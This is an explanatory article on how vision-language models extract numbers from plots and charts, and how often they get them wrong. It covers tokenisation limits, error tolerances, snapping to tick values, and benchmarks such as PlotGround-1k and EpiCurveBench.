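# Reading numbers from time-series plots with vision-language models, and detecting fabricated figures in their reports

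## How a model gets a number out of a plot

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. People use these models to describe time-series plots, which show a quantity measured over time. For example, a technician uploads a plot of a pump's vibration, or an epidemiologist uploads one of weekly case counts in an outbreak, and the model writes a paragraph that gives peaks, dates and percentage changes. Often the plot is the only source available. Berkane and Majumder (2026) point out in *EpiCurveBench* that public-health agencies publish much outbreak data only as images inside PDF reports. The numbers in the model's paragraph may be right, slightly off or without any basis in the plot, and all three look alike in the text.

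### What a plot keeps and what it loses

A line chart shows each measurement as a position, with time on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis. Some plots use both axes for other quantities and show magnitude as colour. A spectrogram shows a signal's strength at each time and frequency, computed over short windows. A scalogram is the corresponding image from a wavelet transform, with scale in place of frequency. In both, a colour map assigns a colour to each magnitude, and a colour bar beside the plot shows the mapping.

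Drawing a plot discards information before the model receives the image. If a recording has 10,000 samples and the plot is 1,000 pixels wide, ten samples share each column of pixels. Plotting software that joins the samples with a line draws a vertical stroke in that column from the lowest of the ten to the highest, which hides their order and their average. Vertical precision is limited too. If 500 pixels cover an axis from 0 to 100, each pixel covers 0.2 units. Colour also limits precision, because a colour map with 256 steps covering 80 decibels of signal strength has steps of about 0.3 decibels.

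How much this matters depends on the number of points in the plot. In Berkane and Majumder's collection of 1,000 epidemic curves, the median series has 52 points, so a typical curve has room for all of them. The longest has 2,148, which would put more than two points in each pixel column of a plot 1,000 pixels wide. Raw audio and vibration recordings also have too many points for each to get its own column.

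### From image to text

A vision-language model usually starts by resizing the image. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) distinguishes three approaches. Early models such as LLaVA 1.5 resample every image to one fixed size. Later ones cut a large image into tiles and add a small version of the whole. A third group accepts images at their original resolution, so the amount of computation varies. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pieces the model has to process, and *ERASE* (2026) puts a 4K image at around 16,000 pieces. Even these flexible models therefore have a pixel limit and shrink images that exceed it.

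Next the model divides the image into small squares, or patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic for Google's Gemma 3, which takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels:

- Patches of 14 by 14 pixels make a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches.
- A neural network, the vision encoder, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers).
- Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 vectors.
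- A final conversion, the projection, gives these vectors the length that the language model expects.

Each of the 256 vectors, known as visual tokens, represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. If a plot's vertical axis is 500 pixels tall and runs from 0 to 100, one token covers about 11 units. Other models use smaller squares. The formulas in *VTCBench* (2025) divide the same image into 784 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, with squares 32 pixels wide, and 1,024 for the older Qwen2.5-VL, with squares 28 pixels wide.

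A model can read a value more finely than the spacing of its token grid, because a token's vector can also record where a line or an edge lies inside its square. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) provide good evidence in *Inside VLM Chart Reading* that vectors do record this. They asked two open models for the exact integer value of bars in plain synthetic charts, with axes that ran to 60 at most. InternVL3.5-8B encodes such a chart as a grid of 16 by 16 tokens, so on the tallest axes each row of tokens spans nearly four units or more. It still gave the right integer for 97.27% of 5,932 questions.

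A model can miss a detail even when resizing has preserved it. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) collected questions about small details that three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered incorrectly from the whole image but correctly after a zoom. They then enlarged the pixels the model had already received, which added no new information. Even when the whole image had been shrunk to a seventeenth of its original pixel count, this fixed 47–73% of the failures. In those cases, the detail had reached the model, but in too few tokens for it to use. The tests covered objects and text in images, not curves, so the percentages may not carry over to plots.

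The language model then receives the visual tokens together with the user's question. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors simply go into the language model's context like the vectors for words. From there the model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, or one or more digits. For an answer made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the probability of the whole is

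P(answer) = P(a₁ | image, question) × P(a₂ | image, question, a₁) × …

A reading of 47.3 comes out of this process in the same way as the word "increasing".

Compare that with plot digitisation by hand, which means recovering the plotted numbers from the image of a plot. In WebPlotDigitizer, a widely used tool, a person clicks two points of known value on each axis and then clicks the data. If the axis points lie at pixel heights p₁ and p₂ and have the values v₁ and v₂, a mark at height p has the value

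v = v₁ + (p − p₁) × (v₂ − v₁) / (p₂ − p₁).

A vision-language model can go from image patches to output tokens without doing this calculation or any other explicit measurement. A model with a code tool can do the calculation, but only if it writes the code.

Training may still teach a model to do something similar to this calculation. Niu and colleagues took pairs of charts that differed by one tick in the height of one bar, and copied internal vectors from the model's run on the first chart into its run on the second. Copying vectors from around the top of the bar moved the model's preference 78% of the way back to the first chart's answer in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 94% in InternVL3.5-8B. Copying vectors from the unchanged body of the bar moved it 33% and 49% of the way. Both models could also combine the bar height from one chart with the axis scale from another and favour the value that the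 two together imply. So the models' answers do depend on height and scale, at least in the cases tested, all of which the models had answered correctly. But the mechanism is less reliable than a formula. When two charts differed in bar height, the models read both correctly about 95% of the time. When the charts differed in axis scale, Qwen read both correctly 72% of the time and InternVL 85%, whereas the calculation above would be equally accurate for either kind of change.

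### Printed labels and unlabelled values

Many charts print each value next to its mark, such as a "42" above a bar. A model can answer questions about these values by finding the right text and copying it. Without the printed value, the model has to find the mark, read the nearest axis labels and estimate how far between them the mark lies. This value estimation requires judging position as well as recognizing text.

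ChartQA, the best-known test set for chart questions, mostly tests whether a model can read printed values. *In-Depth and In-Breadth* (2025) notes that most ChartQA images show the data values explicitly, so a model that cannot estimate values could still score well.

Two experiments tested models on charts with the value labels removed. *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (Islam, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used 1,340 ChartQA charts redrawn without their printed values. GPT-4V fell from 57.5% to 20.5% correct, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision from 52.0% to 38.5%. Some of GPT-4V's drop came from its often declining to answer without labels, which doesn't put a wrong number into a report. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by rendering the same 50 charts with and without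 labels and asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, for every value. The average error was 1.3–1.8% with labels and 7.2–7.4% without, depending on the prompt.

*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) went too far, even for the models of its time, in concluding from similar evidence that most models recognise text and do not reason about what they see. In its own test on charts without printed values, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 66% of questions within 2% of the true value, compared with 22% for GPT-4o. Newer models do better still. In October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of questions about the label-free scientific figures in *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Current models can therefore estimate values, but a high score on charts with printed values does not show how well they do so.

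### Three kinds of wrong number

Take a plot of one day's electricity demand in two office buildings, with an axis from 0 to 100 kilowatts (kW). Building A's line peaks at 80 kW at 14:00. Building B's line peaks at 62 kW at 18:00 and drops almost to zero overnight. A model writes a report that contains these sentences:

| Sentence | What is wrong | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Building A peaked at 74 kW." | The model found the right peak and got its height wrong. | Misread |
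| "Building A's peak was 9% higher than the day before." | Neither the plot nor the data includes the day before. | Fabricated |
| "Building B peaked at 80 kW." | The 80 kW is real, but it is Building A's peak. | Misattributed |

A misread number comes from the right mark on the plot but has the wrong value. A fabricated number has no source in the plot or in the data. The word "fabricated" doesn't imply intent. A misattributed number exists in the data but belongs to a different quantity, period or series than the text says. Much of the literature calls all three "hallucination", which hides the fact that they need different checks. All three sentences are quantitative claims, meaning statements that data can confirm or refute. One day's readings can refute the sentences with the misread and misattributed numbers. The sentence with the fabricated number is about the day before, so a checker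 can establish from those readings only that the number has no support.

A checker can't always tell the kind of error from the sentence alone. The model may have looked at Building B's line and overestimated it by 18 kW, which would make the 80 a misreading that happens to match another number. To be sure, the checker needs the number's provenance, the record of which data and which calculation it came from. Without that record, an exact match with a different series strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that the number came from that series.

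Errors similar to these three also occur in document parsing, the conversion of page images into text and tables. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists errors that a parser can make in running text, including a changed digit, an added sentence with a believable figure that is not on the page, and two swapped figures in a paragraph. It rates all three as critical, which means that each must lower the score of an otherwise perfect page by at least ten points out of 100. The swap is harder to detect automatically because every number in the output also appears on the page.

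### How to score a reading

Few people would call 79.6 kW a wrong reading of Building A's peak, so anyone who measures accuracy has to decide how close is close enough. Write t for the true value and p for the model's reading. Three measures are in common use:

- Relative error is |p − t| / |t|, the error as a share of the true value.
- Error as a share of the axis range is |p − t| / (top of axis − bottom of axis).
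- Absolute error is |p − t|, in the units of the plot.

Each measure of error needs a cut-off, or tolerance. A relative-error tolerance is the largest relative error at which an answer still counts as correct. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a set of chart questions, adapts the metric commonly used for such tests and keeps its 5% margin. Berkane and Majumder count a point as entirely wrong if it is off by more than 1% of the axis range. An absolute tolerance allows a fixed error, such as 1 kW either way.

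For values in the upper part of the axis the measures differ by modest factors. Near zero they have little to do with one another. Suppose Building B's true demand at 03:00 is 0.4 kW and the model reports 1.2 kW, and compare that with a reading of 83 kW for Building A's peak:

| True value | Reading | Relative error | Share of axis range | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 kW | 1.2 kW | 200% (fails at 5%) | 0.8% (passes at 1%) | 0.8 kW (passes at 1 kW) |
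| 80 kW | 83 kW | 3.75% (passes at 5%) | 3% (fails at 1%) | 3 kW (fails at 1 kW) |

On a plot 500 pixels tall, the overnight reading is 4 pixels too high and the peak reading is 15 pixels too high. Under a 5% limit on relative error, the overnight reading fails and the peak reading passes, even though the overnight reading is off by fewer pixels. To pass, it would have to be within 0.02 kW of the true value, or a tenth of a pixel. But a reader who wants to know how much power the building wastes at night has good reason to care that the reading is three times the true value, so the choice of error measure depends on what the number is for.

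Relative error is undefined when the true value is zero, because it divides by that value. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) sets a floor of 0.00000001 on the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In practice, when the true value is zero, this fails any reading that a person could tell from zero. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which scores computed properties of time series, allows a 25% relative error, or an absolute error below 0.25 when the true value is practically zero. The allowed error therefore jumps a thousandfold, from 0.00025 at a true value of 0.001 to 0.25 at a true value of 0.

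A scoring rule can also combine measures from the start. *PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026), whose engineering plots include waveforms and spectrograms, accepts a reading that meets either an absolute or a relative tolerance, with both set separately for each quantity. Another measure, from He and colleagues, instead divides the error by the largest value in the chart. In their example, a reading of 0.1 for a true value of 0.001 has a relative error of 9,900%, although the two points are indistinguishable by eye on a chart from 0 to 100.

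Relative error also depends on where the scale's zero is. If a model reads 0.4 °C as 1.2 °C, the error is 200%. In kelvin, the same values are 273.55 and 274.35, and the error is 0.3%. Dates are an extreme case, because a 5% margin around the year 2008 would accept answers about a century off. *ChartQAPro* therefore applies its 5% margin only to ordinary numbers and requires an exact match for years.

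The usual error cut-offs for counting an answer as correct are weakly justified. Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 2% instead of 5% because human estimates in a preliminary study consistently fell within that margin, but on the finished test, human readers met it on 78.64% of the questions.

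## Reading one value off an axis

The simplest plot-reading task is to read one value, such as Building B's demand at its evening peak. On a line chart, the reader picks the right line, follows it to the right time, and interpolates between the nearest labelled ticks below and above that point.

Call the ticks' pixel heights p₁ and p₂ and their values v₁ and v₂, as in the digitisation formula. A mark at height p then lies between them at the fraction

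f = (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁).

On a linear axis, the formula becomes

v = v₁ + f × (v₂ − v₁).

If the ticks for 60 and 80 kW are 100 pixels apart and Building B's peak is 10 pixels above the 60 kW tick, then f = 0.1 and v = 62 kW.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios instead of equal differences, so

v = v₁ × (v₂ / v₁)^f.

Zhang and colleagues often found logarithmic axes when they inspected wrong answers from 2026 models. In one case, a model answered 300 when the true value was 252.59. If the ticks for 100 and 1,000 are 300 pixels apart, the true value has f = 0.402 and lies 121 pixels above the lower tick, while 300 has f = 0.477 and lies 143 pixels above it. An error of about 22 pixels therefore makes the reading 19% too high. The model probably treated the axis as logarithmic, because linear interpolation at the true value's height would have given 462.

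The same pixel error can produce a larger relative error on a linear axis than on a logarithmic one. On a linear axis of the same length from 100 to 1,000, 22 pixels span about 67 units, which is 27% of 252.59 but only 7% of 950. On the logarithmic axis, the relative error is the same everywhere. Logarithmic axes are harder to read accurately when they cover several powers of ten, as they usually do. If five powers of ten share 500 pixels, a reading has to land within about 2 pixels of the mark to be within 5% of the true value.

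On a time-series plot, the horizontal axis adds another source of error. Suppose Building B's demand falls steadily from 62 kW at 18:00 to 2 kW at 22:00, on a plot with 40 pixels per hour. At 20:00 the line is at 32 kW. A model that looks 10 pixels too far to the left reads the value for 19:45, which is 35.75 kW. That is 12% too high, even if the model interpolates perfectly on the vertical axis.

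### PlotGround-1k

The best evidence on how well models read single values comes from PlotGround-1k, a question set that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026. It uses figures from real papers, together with the data that the papers' authors deposited. Many earlier tests, such as Ravishankara's PlotChain, use charts made for the purpose from known numbers.

The starting point was 37,635 preprints from 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. Of these, 10,540 came with a machine-readable data table. Coding agents running Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 matched figures to tables and looked for panels whose plotted values they could recompute with simple operations such as averages, ratios and logarithms. They accepted 3,894 of the 22,541 panels they examined. One reason for rejecting a panel was that it printed the exact values. The agents then wrote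 questions about single marks, such as the mean head-twitch count at 1 mg/kg in panel b, and computed the answers from the tables. Human reviewers checked all 1,205 candidate questions and kept 1,119, from 1,066 papers.

Sixteen models received the whole figure, with its longer side capped at 1,600 pixels, and one question at a time. They ran with default settings and without the paper's text. The share of answers within each relative-error tolerance was as follows.

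| Model | Within 5% | Within 2% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.8% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 77.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 38.2% |
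| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Inkling | 50.3% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 50.3% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 47.0% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp | 28.6% | 17.0% |

With 1,119 questions, chance can move a score by two or three percentage points, so neighbouring models in the table may be equally good. The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance.

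Tightening the tolerance from 5% to 2% lowers every model's score by 11 to 24 points. The weakest model drops the fewest points but loses 41% of the answers it had right at 5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol loses 16%. If errors were spread evenly across the 5% band, each model would lose 60% of its correct answers, so most accepted readings are much closer to the true value than the tolerance requires.

People with a digitising tool do better than any of the models, although the comparison is rough. Reviewers read each target value with WebPlotDigitizer. The first check required a reading within 2% of the computed answer, and 1,074 of the 1,205 candidate questions passed. All 86 rejected questions came from the remaining 131, so people met the 2% tolerance on at least 96% of the final set. GPT-5.6 Sol met it on 73.8%. Part of the difference arises because the check removed questions that the reviewers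 couldn't read.

Models that reasoned longer did not read values more accurately. Kimi K3 wrote an average of 5,545 tokens per question and came within 5% on 62.5% of questions, while Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 105 tokens and reached 74.4%. The instructions allowed models to answer "null", but all sixteen gave a number every time, so a user gets no warning when a reading is a guess.

These scores probably overstate how well the same models read time-series plots in general. Only 86 questions concern line plots, compared with 423 on bar charts and 268 on volcano plots, which are scatter plots of how much each gene changed and how statistically significant the change was. With so few questions, a score of 80% on line plots has a margin of error of more than eight points either way. The line plot questions also ask for the value at a labelled horizontal position. A model never has to find 19:45 between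 the labels for 18:00 and 21:00, so the horizontal error from the earlier example hardly arises. Line plots weren't the hardest type for any model, though. Among the five most common types, each of the sixteen models scored lowest on either scatter or volcano plots, perhaps because finding one named point in a cloud of points is harder than finding a bar.

The question selection favoured readable marks. The agents preferred large marks with space around them and wrote at most two questions per figure. They also read each value off the figure and dropped the question if their reading was at least 15% away from the computed answer. This step was meant to catch figures matched to the wrong tables, but it must also have removed some correctly matched marks that were hard to read. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to the full range of scientific figures.

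### What the newest models' scores measure

PlotGround-1k predates or omits the strongest models of late 2026. Developers report chart results for some of these models, but mostly on tests where reading a value is only one part of the task.

The closest is *Chartography*, a set of 100 tasks written by professionals who use charts in their work. According to Surge AI, the company that built it, the questions require models to estimate unlabelled values. They also require models to trace overlapping features, apply the conventions of a field and combine several readings into one answer. The charts include candlestick charts, growth curves and Bode plots, which engineers use to show how a system responds at different frequencies. In August 2026, *Chartography* (2026) put the best model at 45.0%. The table that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 later in the year has much higher scores:

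| Model | Chartography score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.2% |

The table covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, not their successors GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. With only 100 tasks, the differences among the top three are too small to rank them. The rise from 45% to over 70% is large enough to be real, and models have probably improved at estimating unlabelled values as well as at everything else the tasks require. But the score cannot be converted into an accuracy for single readings. If a task needs three independent readings and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 73%. A model could also read every value well and still fail a task because it did not know a convention.

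Other evidence on recent models is less useful here. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model "can extract precise numbers from detailed scientific figures", but gave no error rate. Models have scored above 90% on CharXiv, a widely used test on charts from research papers. The test covers describing basic elements and reasoning across several elements, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it does not cover recovering plotted values. The scores also depend partly on the particular questions. Mercor, which maintains an extended version of the test, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 92.1% on the original and 82.9% on the extended version. Qwen 3.8 Max drops from 94.1% to 82.9%. The new questions may be harder, or the models may have seen some of the old ones in training.

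### Figures with several panels

Scientific figures and monitoring dashboards often put several plots into one image, which leaves fewer pixels for each. In a figure 1,600 pixels wide with three panels side by side, each panel is a little over 500 pixels wide, including its axis labels. The model also has to find the right panel before looking for the mark.

In *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, Evans, Naiman and colleagues (2026) tested smaller and mid-range versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 on 200 synthetic figures containing line plots, scatter plots, histograms and contour plots. About 41% of the figures had more than one panel. Some questions asked how many panels a figure has, what kind of plot is in a given panel, how many bars a histogram has, and what the titles and axis labels are. Others asked for the mean of the plotted data or about overall features, such as whether a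 line looks straight.

GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 became markedly less accurate at naming the kind of plot as the number of panels grew, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini with high reasoning stayed about level. Most models also made more character errors in vertical-axis labels than in horizontal ones. Evans and colleagues suggest that the rotated text is harder to read and that models may confuse it with the label of a colour bar. Such errors can lead a model to report a value with the wrong unit or as the wrong quantity.

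The only numerical estimate in the study was the mean. Its score was twice the difference between the estimate and the true mean, divided by the sum of their absolute values, so scores run from −2 to 2 and a perfect answer scores zero. Among the cheaper models, Gemini's scores clustered most tightly around zero, and versions with more reasoning generally did better. Longer answers brought no clear benefit for the single readings in PlotGround-1k, possibly because estimating a mean requires a model to combine many positions, while a single reading does not.

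Evans and colleagues break these estimates down by plot type, not by number of panels, and the breakdown omits line plots. The study therefore shows that extra panels can hurt recognition in small models, but not whether they make numerical readings worse. PlotGround-1k doesn't show this either, because most of its figures have several panels and its questions have no matching single-panel versions.

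### Answers that land on ticks

Models often give the value of a labelled tick when the mark is visibly somewhere else. The clearest example in PlotGround-1k is a horizontal bar with a value of 4.99, which extends well past the last label on an axis labelled 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Eight of the sixteen models answered exactly 4. Three answered 5, one answered 4.2, one answered 4.5, and the rest were further off, with answers as high as 40.

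Zhang and colleagues call this snapping and suggest that models locate the mark relative to the nearest tick, then report that tick or a nearby round number. They found the pattern by reviewing representative errors and do not say how common it is. On a linear axis from 0 to 100 with ticks every 20 units and values spread evenly along it, a model that always answered with the nearest tick would be within 5% of the true value for about 25% of the values and within 2% for about 10%. The best models score far higher than that, so they must interpolate most of the time.

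Snapping can also go unnoticed. If a model reports Building B's 62 kW peak as 60 kW, the error is 3.2%. A benchmark with a 5% tolerance would count this reading as correct even though the model did not interpolate, while a 2% tolerance would catch the error. A report writer who compared the 60 kW reading with the previous day's peak of 61 kW would conclude that the peak had fallen, when it had risen.

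Similar errors occur with measuring instruments. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) introduced MeasureBench, which has 2,442 questions about images of gauges, rulers, clocks and meters, and accepts any answer within a stated interval, such as 64 ± 2 psi on a pressure gauge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 18 models, named the right unit on 96.2% of the photographs but gave an acceptable value on only 30.7%. It was correct on 80.2% of digital displays, but only 31.5% of dials and 21.9% of straight scales. Models confused neighbouring ticks, misjudged pointer positions and matched ticks to the wrong numbers. These results are from late 2025, and photographs add glare and tilt that a plot doesn't have. Even so, reading a scale instead of a digital display is like reading an unlabelled value on a chart instead of a printed label.

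Some training material may encourage snapping. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes this written guidance for chart questions: use the nearest labelled gridline or tick, and "do not estimate between lines". A model that followed it would read Building B's peak as 60. The guidance can raise a test score if most of the correct answers lie on gridlines, and it may prevent false precision. But it is bad advice for plots of measured data, because measured values seldom fall exactly on a tick.

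### Where the position gets lost

A model can misplace a mark because the image vectors don't contain the mark's position, or because they contain it in a form that the language model fails to use. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B. They used scatter plots with 1 to 16 points, each with its own combination of shape and colour, on axes from 0 to 8.

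Their main tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier that someone trains to predict a fact from a model's internal vectors. Here, the fact was the coordinates of a particular point, such as the red square. If the probe succeeds on images that it has not seen, the vectors contain the coordinates in an accessible form. Probes on the vision encoder found the coordinates with 100% accuracy in all three models. Inside the language model they did worse:

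| Model | Probe accuracy inside the language model | Model's own answers on position |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Drops sharply and does not recover | 41.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | Rises through the layers but stays below the encoder | 63.9% |
| InternVL3 14B | Stays fairly high | 91.5% |

Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is passing information from the vision encoder to the language model. In a second experiment that supports this conclusion, they gave LLaMA and LLaVA-OneVision the correct coordinates as text, and both became much better at questions such as how far apart two points are. The models could do most of the arithmetic once they had the coordinates, so their errors had come largely from extracting the positions.

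All the points were at whole-number coordinates, level with a tick on both axes, so a model that always snapped to the nearest tick would have got every position right. Perfect probe accuracy therefore shows that the encoder stores a position to the nearest eighth or so of the axis, but not that it stores differences as small as the tenth of a tick interval between 60 and 62 kW. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, as Tartaglini and colleagues note.

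The bottleneck doesn't have to be permanent, either. Training on 100,000 examples raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on position questions from 41.9% to 88.0% and LLaMA-3.2's from 63.9% to 91.7% without changing their architectures, which is evidence against the "fundamental architectural constraints" the study describes. The study also tested two stronger models from 2025, though it didn't probe them. GPT-5 got 100.0% of the position questions right and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99.6%. On the photographs in MeasureBench, the same two models gave an acceptable value only 19.9% and 21.1% of the time. The images differ in many ways, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it shows that a model can match points to ticks perfectly and still be poor at reading a scale.

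Other studies suggest that information about position can spread between patches, rather than simply being present up to some stage and missing afterwards. In the scatter-plot study, all the information relevant to the answer was at first in the vectors for the patches that contained the points, then spread to other patches deeper in the encoder. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same kind of spread in several Qwen models and Gemma 3, where neighbouring background patches also carried information about the order of objects. Methods that save computation by discarding "empty" background tokens could therefore also discard some of the information about position.

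The language model can also rebuild spatial information. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) studied how LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 draw boxes around objects in photographs. It found that only residual signals of each token's place in the image reach the language model, which uses them to reconstruct an approximate grid. Similarly, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that, on tasks that involve outlining objects, the best image vectors inside the language model did better than the ones it had received. On some tasks, they were still worse than those of the original vision encoder before its joint training with the language model.

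Of the results on photographs, the one on tiling is the most suggestive for plots. InternVL3.5 receives an image both as high-resolution tiles and as a small version of the whole. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed the object from the small version, accuracy at locating it fell by 36.4 points, compared with 9.7 points when they removed it from the tiles. If the same holds for charts, cutting a plot into sharp tiles would help a model read the labels more than it would help it place a mark between two ticks. This would need testing on charts, because what a vision model encodes for one kind of image often fails to transfer to another. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, found such failures even for the step from two objects to three.

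Niu and colleagues also copied vectors one layer at a time in their work on bar charts, which gives a rough order of events inside the language model. Copying the vectors at the legend changed the answer mainly in the early layers. In the middle layers, the information about which bar was meant had moved to the words in the question that name the series. The vectors for bar height and axis scale continued to affect the answer until later layers. This is consistent with the model first identifying the right series and then working out the value. The experiment included no wrong answers, so it can't show where a failed reading goes wrong.

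A larger language model does not make up for weak visual information, at least in the one model family where the comparison is fairly direct. The versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, which have vision encoders of the same size, scored 14.6%, 11.7% and 14.5% on the photographs in MeasureBench. The largest version also answered "10:10" for 73% of the photographed clocks, which *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* attributes to expectations learned from text overriding the image.

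These studies do not cover the most relevant case, in which a model reads 62 kW as 60. Explaining that error would require probing for positions between ticks at every stage from encoder to answer, but the studies used positions on ticks, whole objects or correct readings. They also used open models, since outsiders cannot inspect the internal vectors of GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 4. In practice, a model with a code tool can avoid much of the problem by measuring pixels. Claude Sonnet 5 came within 5% on 74.4% of the original PlotGround questions when it answered directly. As a coding agent that cropped figures and usually measured pixel positions, it came within 5% on 90.0% of 500 reworded questions, though it also had the paper's text and images at a different resolution.

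## Recovering a whole curve

To report a day's total electricity use, or how long demand stayed above 50 kW, a model needs the whole curve. If the plot of Buildings A and B shows hourly values, the model has to produce 24 numbers per building, in the right order and at the right times. If it skips 09:00 and numbers the remaining values consecutively, Building B's evening peak moves from 18:00 to 17:00, even though its height is right. If it switches to the wrong line where the two cross, every later number is assigned to the wrong building. A misread axis also affects more than a single reading. *LinePilot Digitizer* (Ma, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that calibration errors carry over to every recovered point. If the model reads a 0 to 100 kW axis as 0 to 80 kW, the whole curve is 20% too low.

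It isn't always clear how many points the model should return. A bar chart has one value per bar, but a continuous line could become a table of hourly, daily or weekly values. *ParseBench* (2026), a test of document conversion, raises this problem for a stock-price line and avoids it by checking up to ten chosen points per chart instead of a full table.

The image also limits how exact the points can be. *StochIKM* (2026), a method for recovering patient data from survival curves, puts the limit at about one pixel column in time and half the line's thickness in height. For a line 4 pixels thick on a plot where 500 pixels cover 100 kW, the height limit is about 0.4 kW.

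### EpiCurveBench

EpiCurveBench is the most thorough test of whole-curve recovery. It contains 1,000 epidemic curves, and Berkane and Majumder published its current form in May 2026. The curves show cases, hospitalisations or deaths from 14 diseases between 1849 and 2025. About 71% are line charts, 16% are bar charts and 13% combine the two. The median chart has two series and 156 points, and the largest has 8,592 points. Many have thin bars, overlapping series or tiny rotated labels, and some are poor scans of old reports.

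The source also published the numbers for 900 of the charts, most of which came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Berkane and Majumder chose the other 100 for their variety of style, and two people independently digitised them by clicking every visible point in WebPlotDigitizer. This can take up to three hours for a complex chart.

The study tested four general-purpose models, all from 2025. Their instructions asked for a table with every time point, including those without a label on the axis. Each model ran with minimal reasoning, with high reasoning, and with high reasoning plus a Python tool that could crop and enlarge the image. These are the similarity scores on all 1,000 charts:

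| Model | Minimal reasoning | High reasoning | High reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.5% | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4% | 43.9% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% | 42.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.1% | 27.5% | 29.5% |

Two smaller systems built specifically for charts, OneChart and TinyChart, scored 9.4% and 11.4%.

The September 2025 version, by Berkane and Majumder, had only 100 charts, and the best score on it was 25%. The charts and the methods tested have changed since, so the rise to 52.3% doesn't measure progress. There is also no comparable result for the models of late 2026. PlotGround-1k tests some of them, but only on individual values, and Zhang and colleagues leave complete series to future work.

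### How the similarity score works

The score, EpiCurveSimilarity, starts by matching each extracted series to a true series with a similar name. It then lines up the two lists of values in order, at the lowest possible cost. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the extracted values and t₁, t₂ and so on for the true ones. C(i, j) is the lowest cost of lining up the first i extracted values with the first j true ones, and it is the smallest of three options:

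- C(i−1, j−1) + D(pᵢ, tⱼ), which pairs the two latest values
- C(i−1, j) + 1, which treats the extracted value as surplus
- C(i, j−1) + 1, which treats the true value as missing

The calculation starts from C(0, 0) = 0, C(i, 0) = i and C(0, j) = j. The cost D of a pair is the difference between its values as a share of the axis range, as long as that share is at most 1%. Above 1%, the cost jumps to 1, the same as for a missing point. If the extracted series has M values and the true one has N, then

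score = 1 − C(M, N) / (number of pairs + number of missing and surplus points).

Take the true series 0, 50, 100, 50 on an axis from 0 to 100:

| Extracted series | Error | Cost | Pairs + gaps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 50, 99.5, 50 | Peak 0.5 too low | 0.005 | 4 + 0 | 0.999 |
| 0, 50, 90, 50 | Peak 10 too low | 1 | 4 + 0 | 0.75 |
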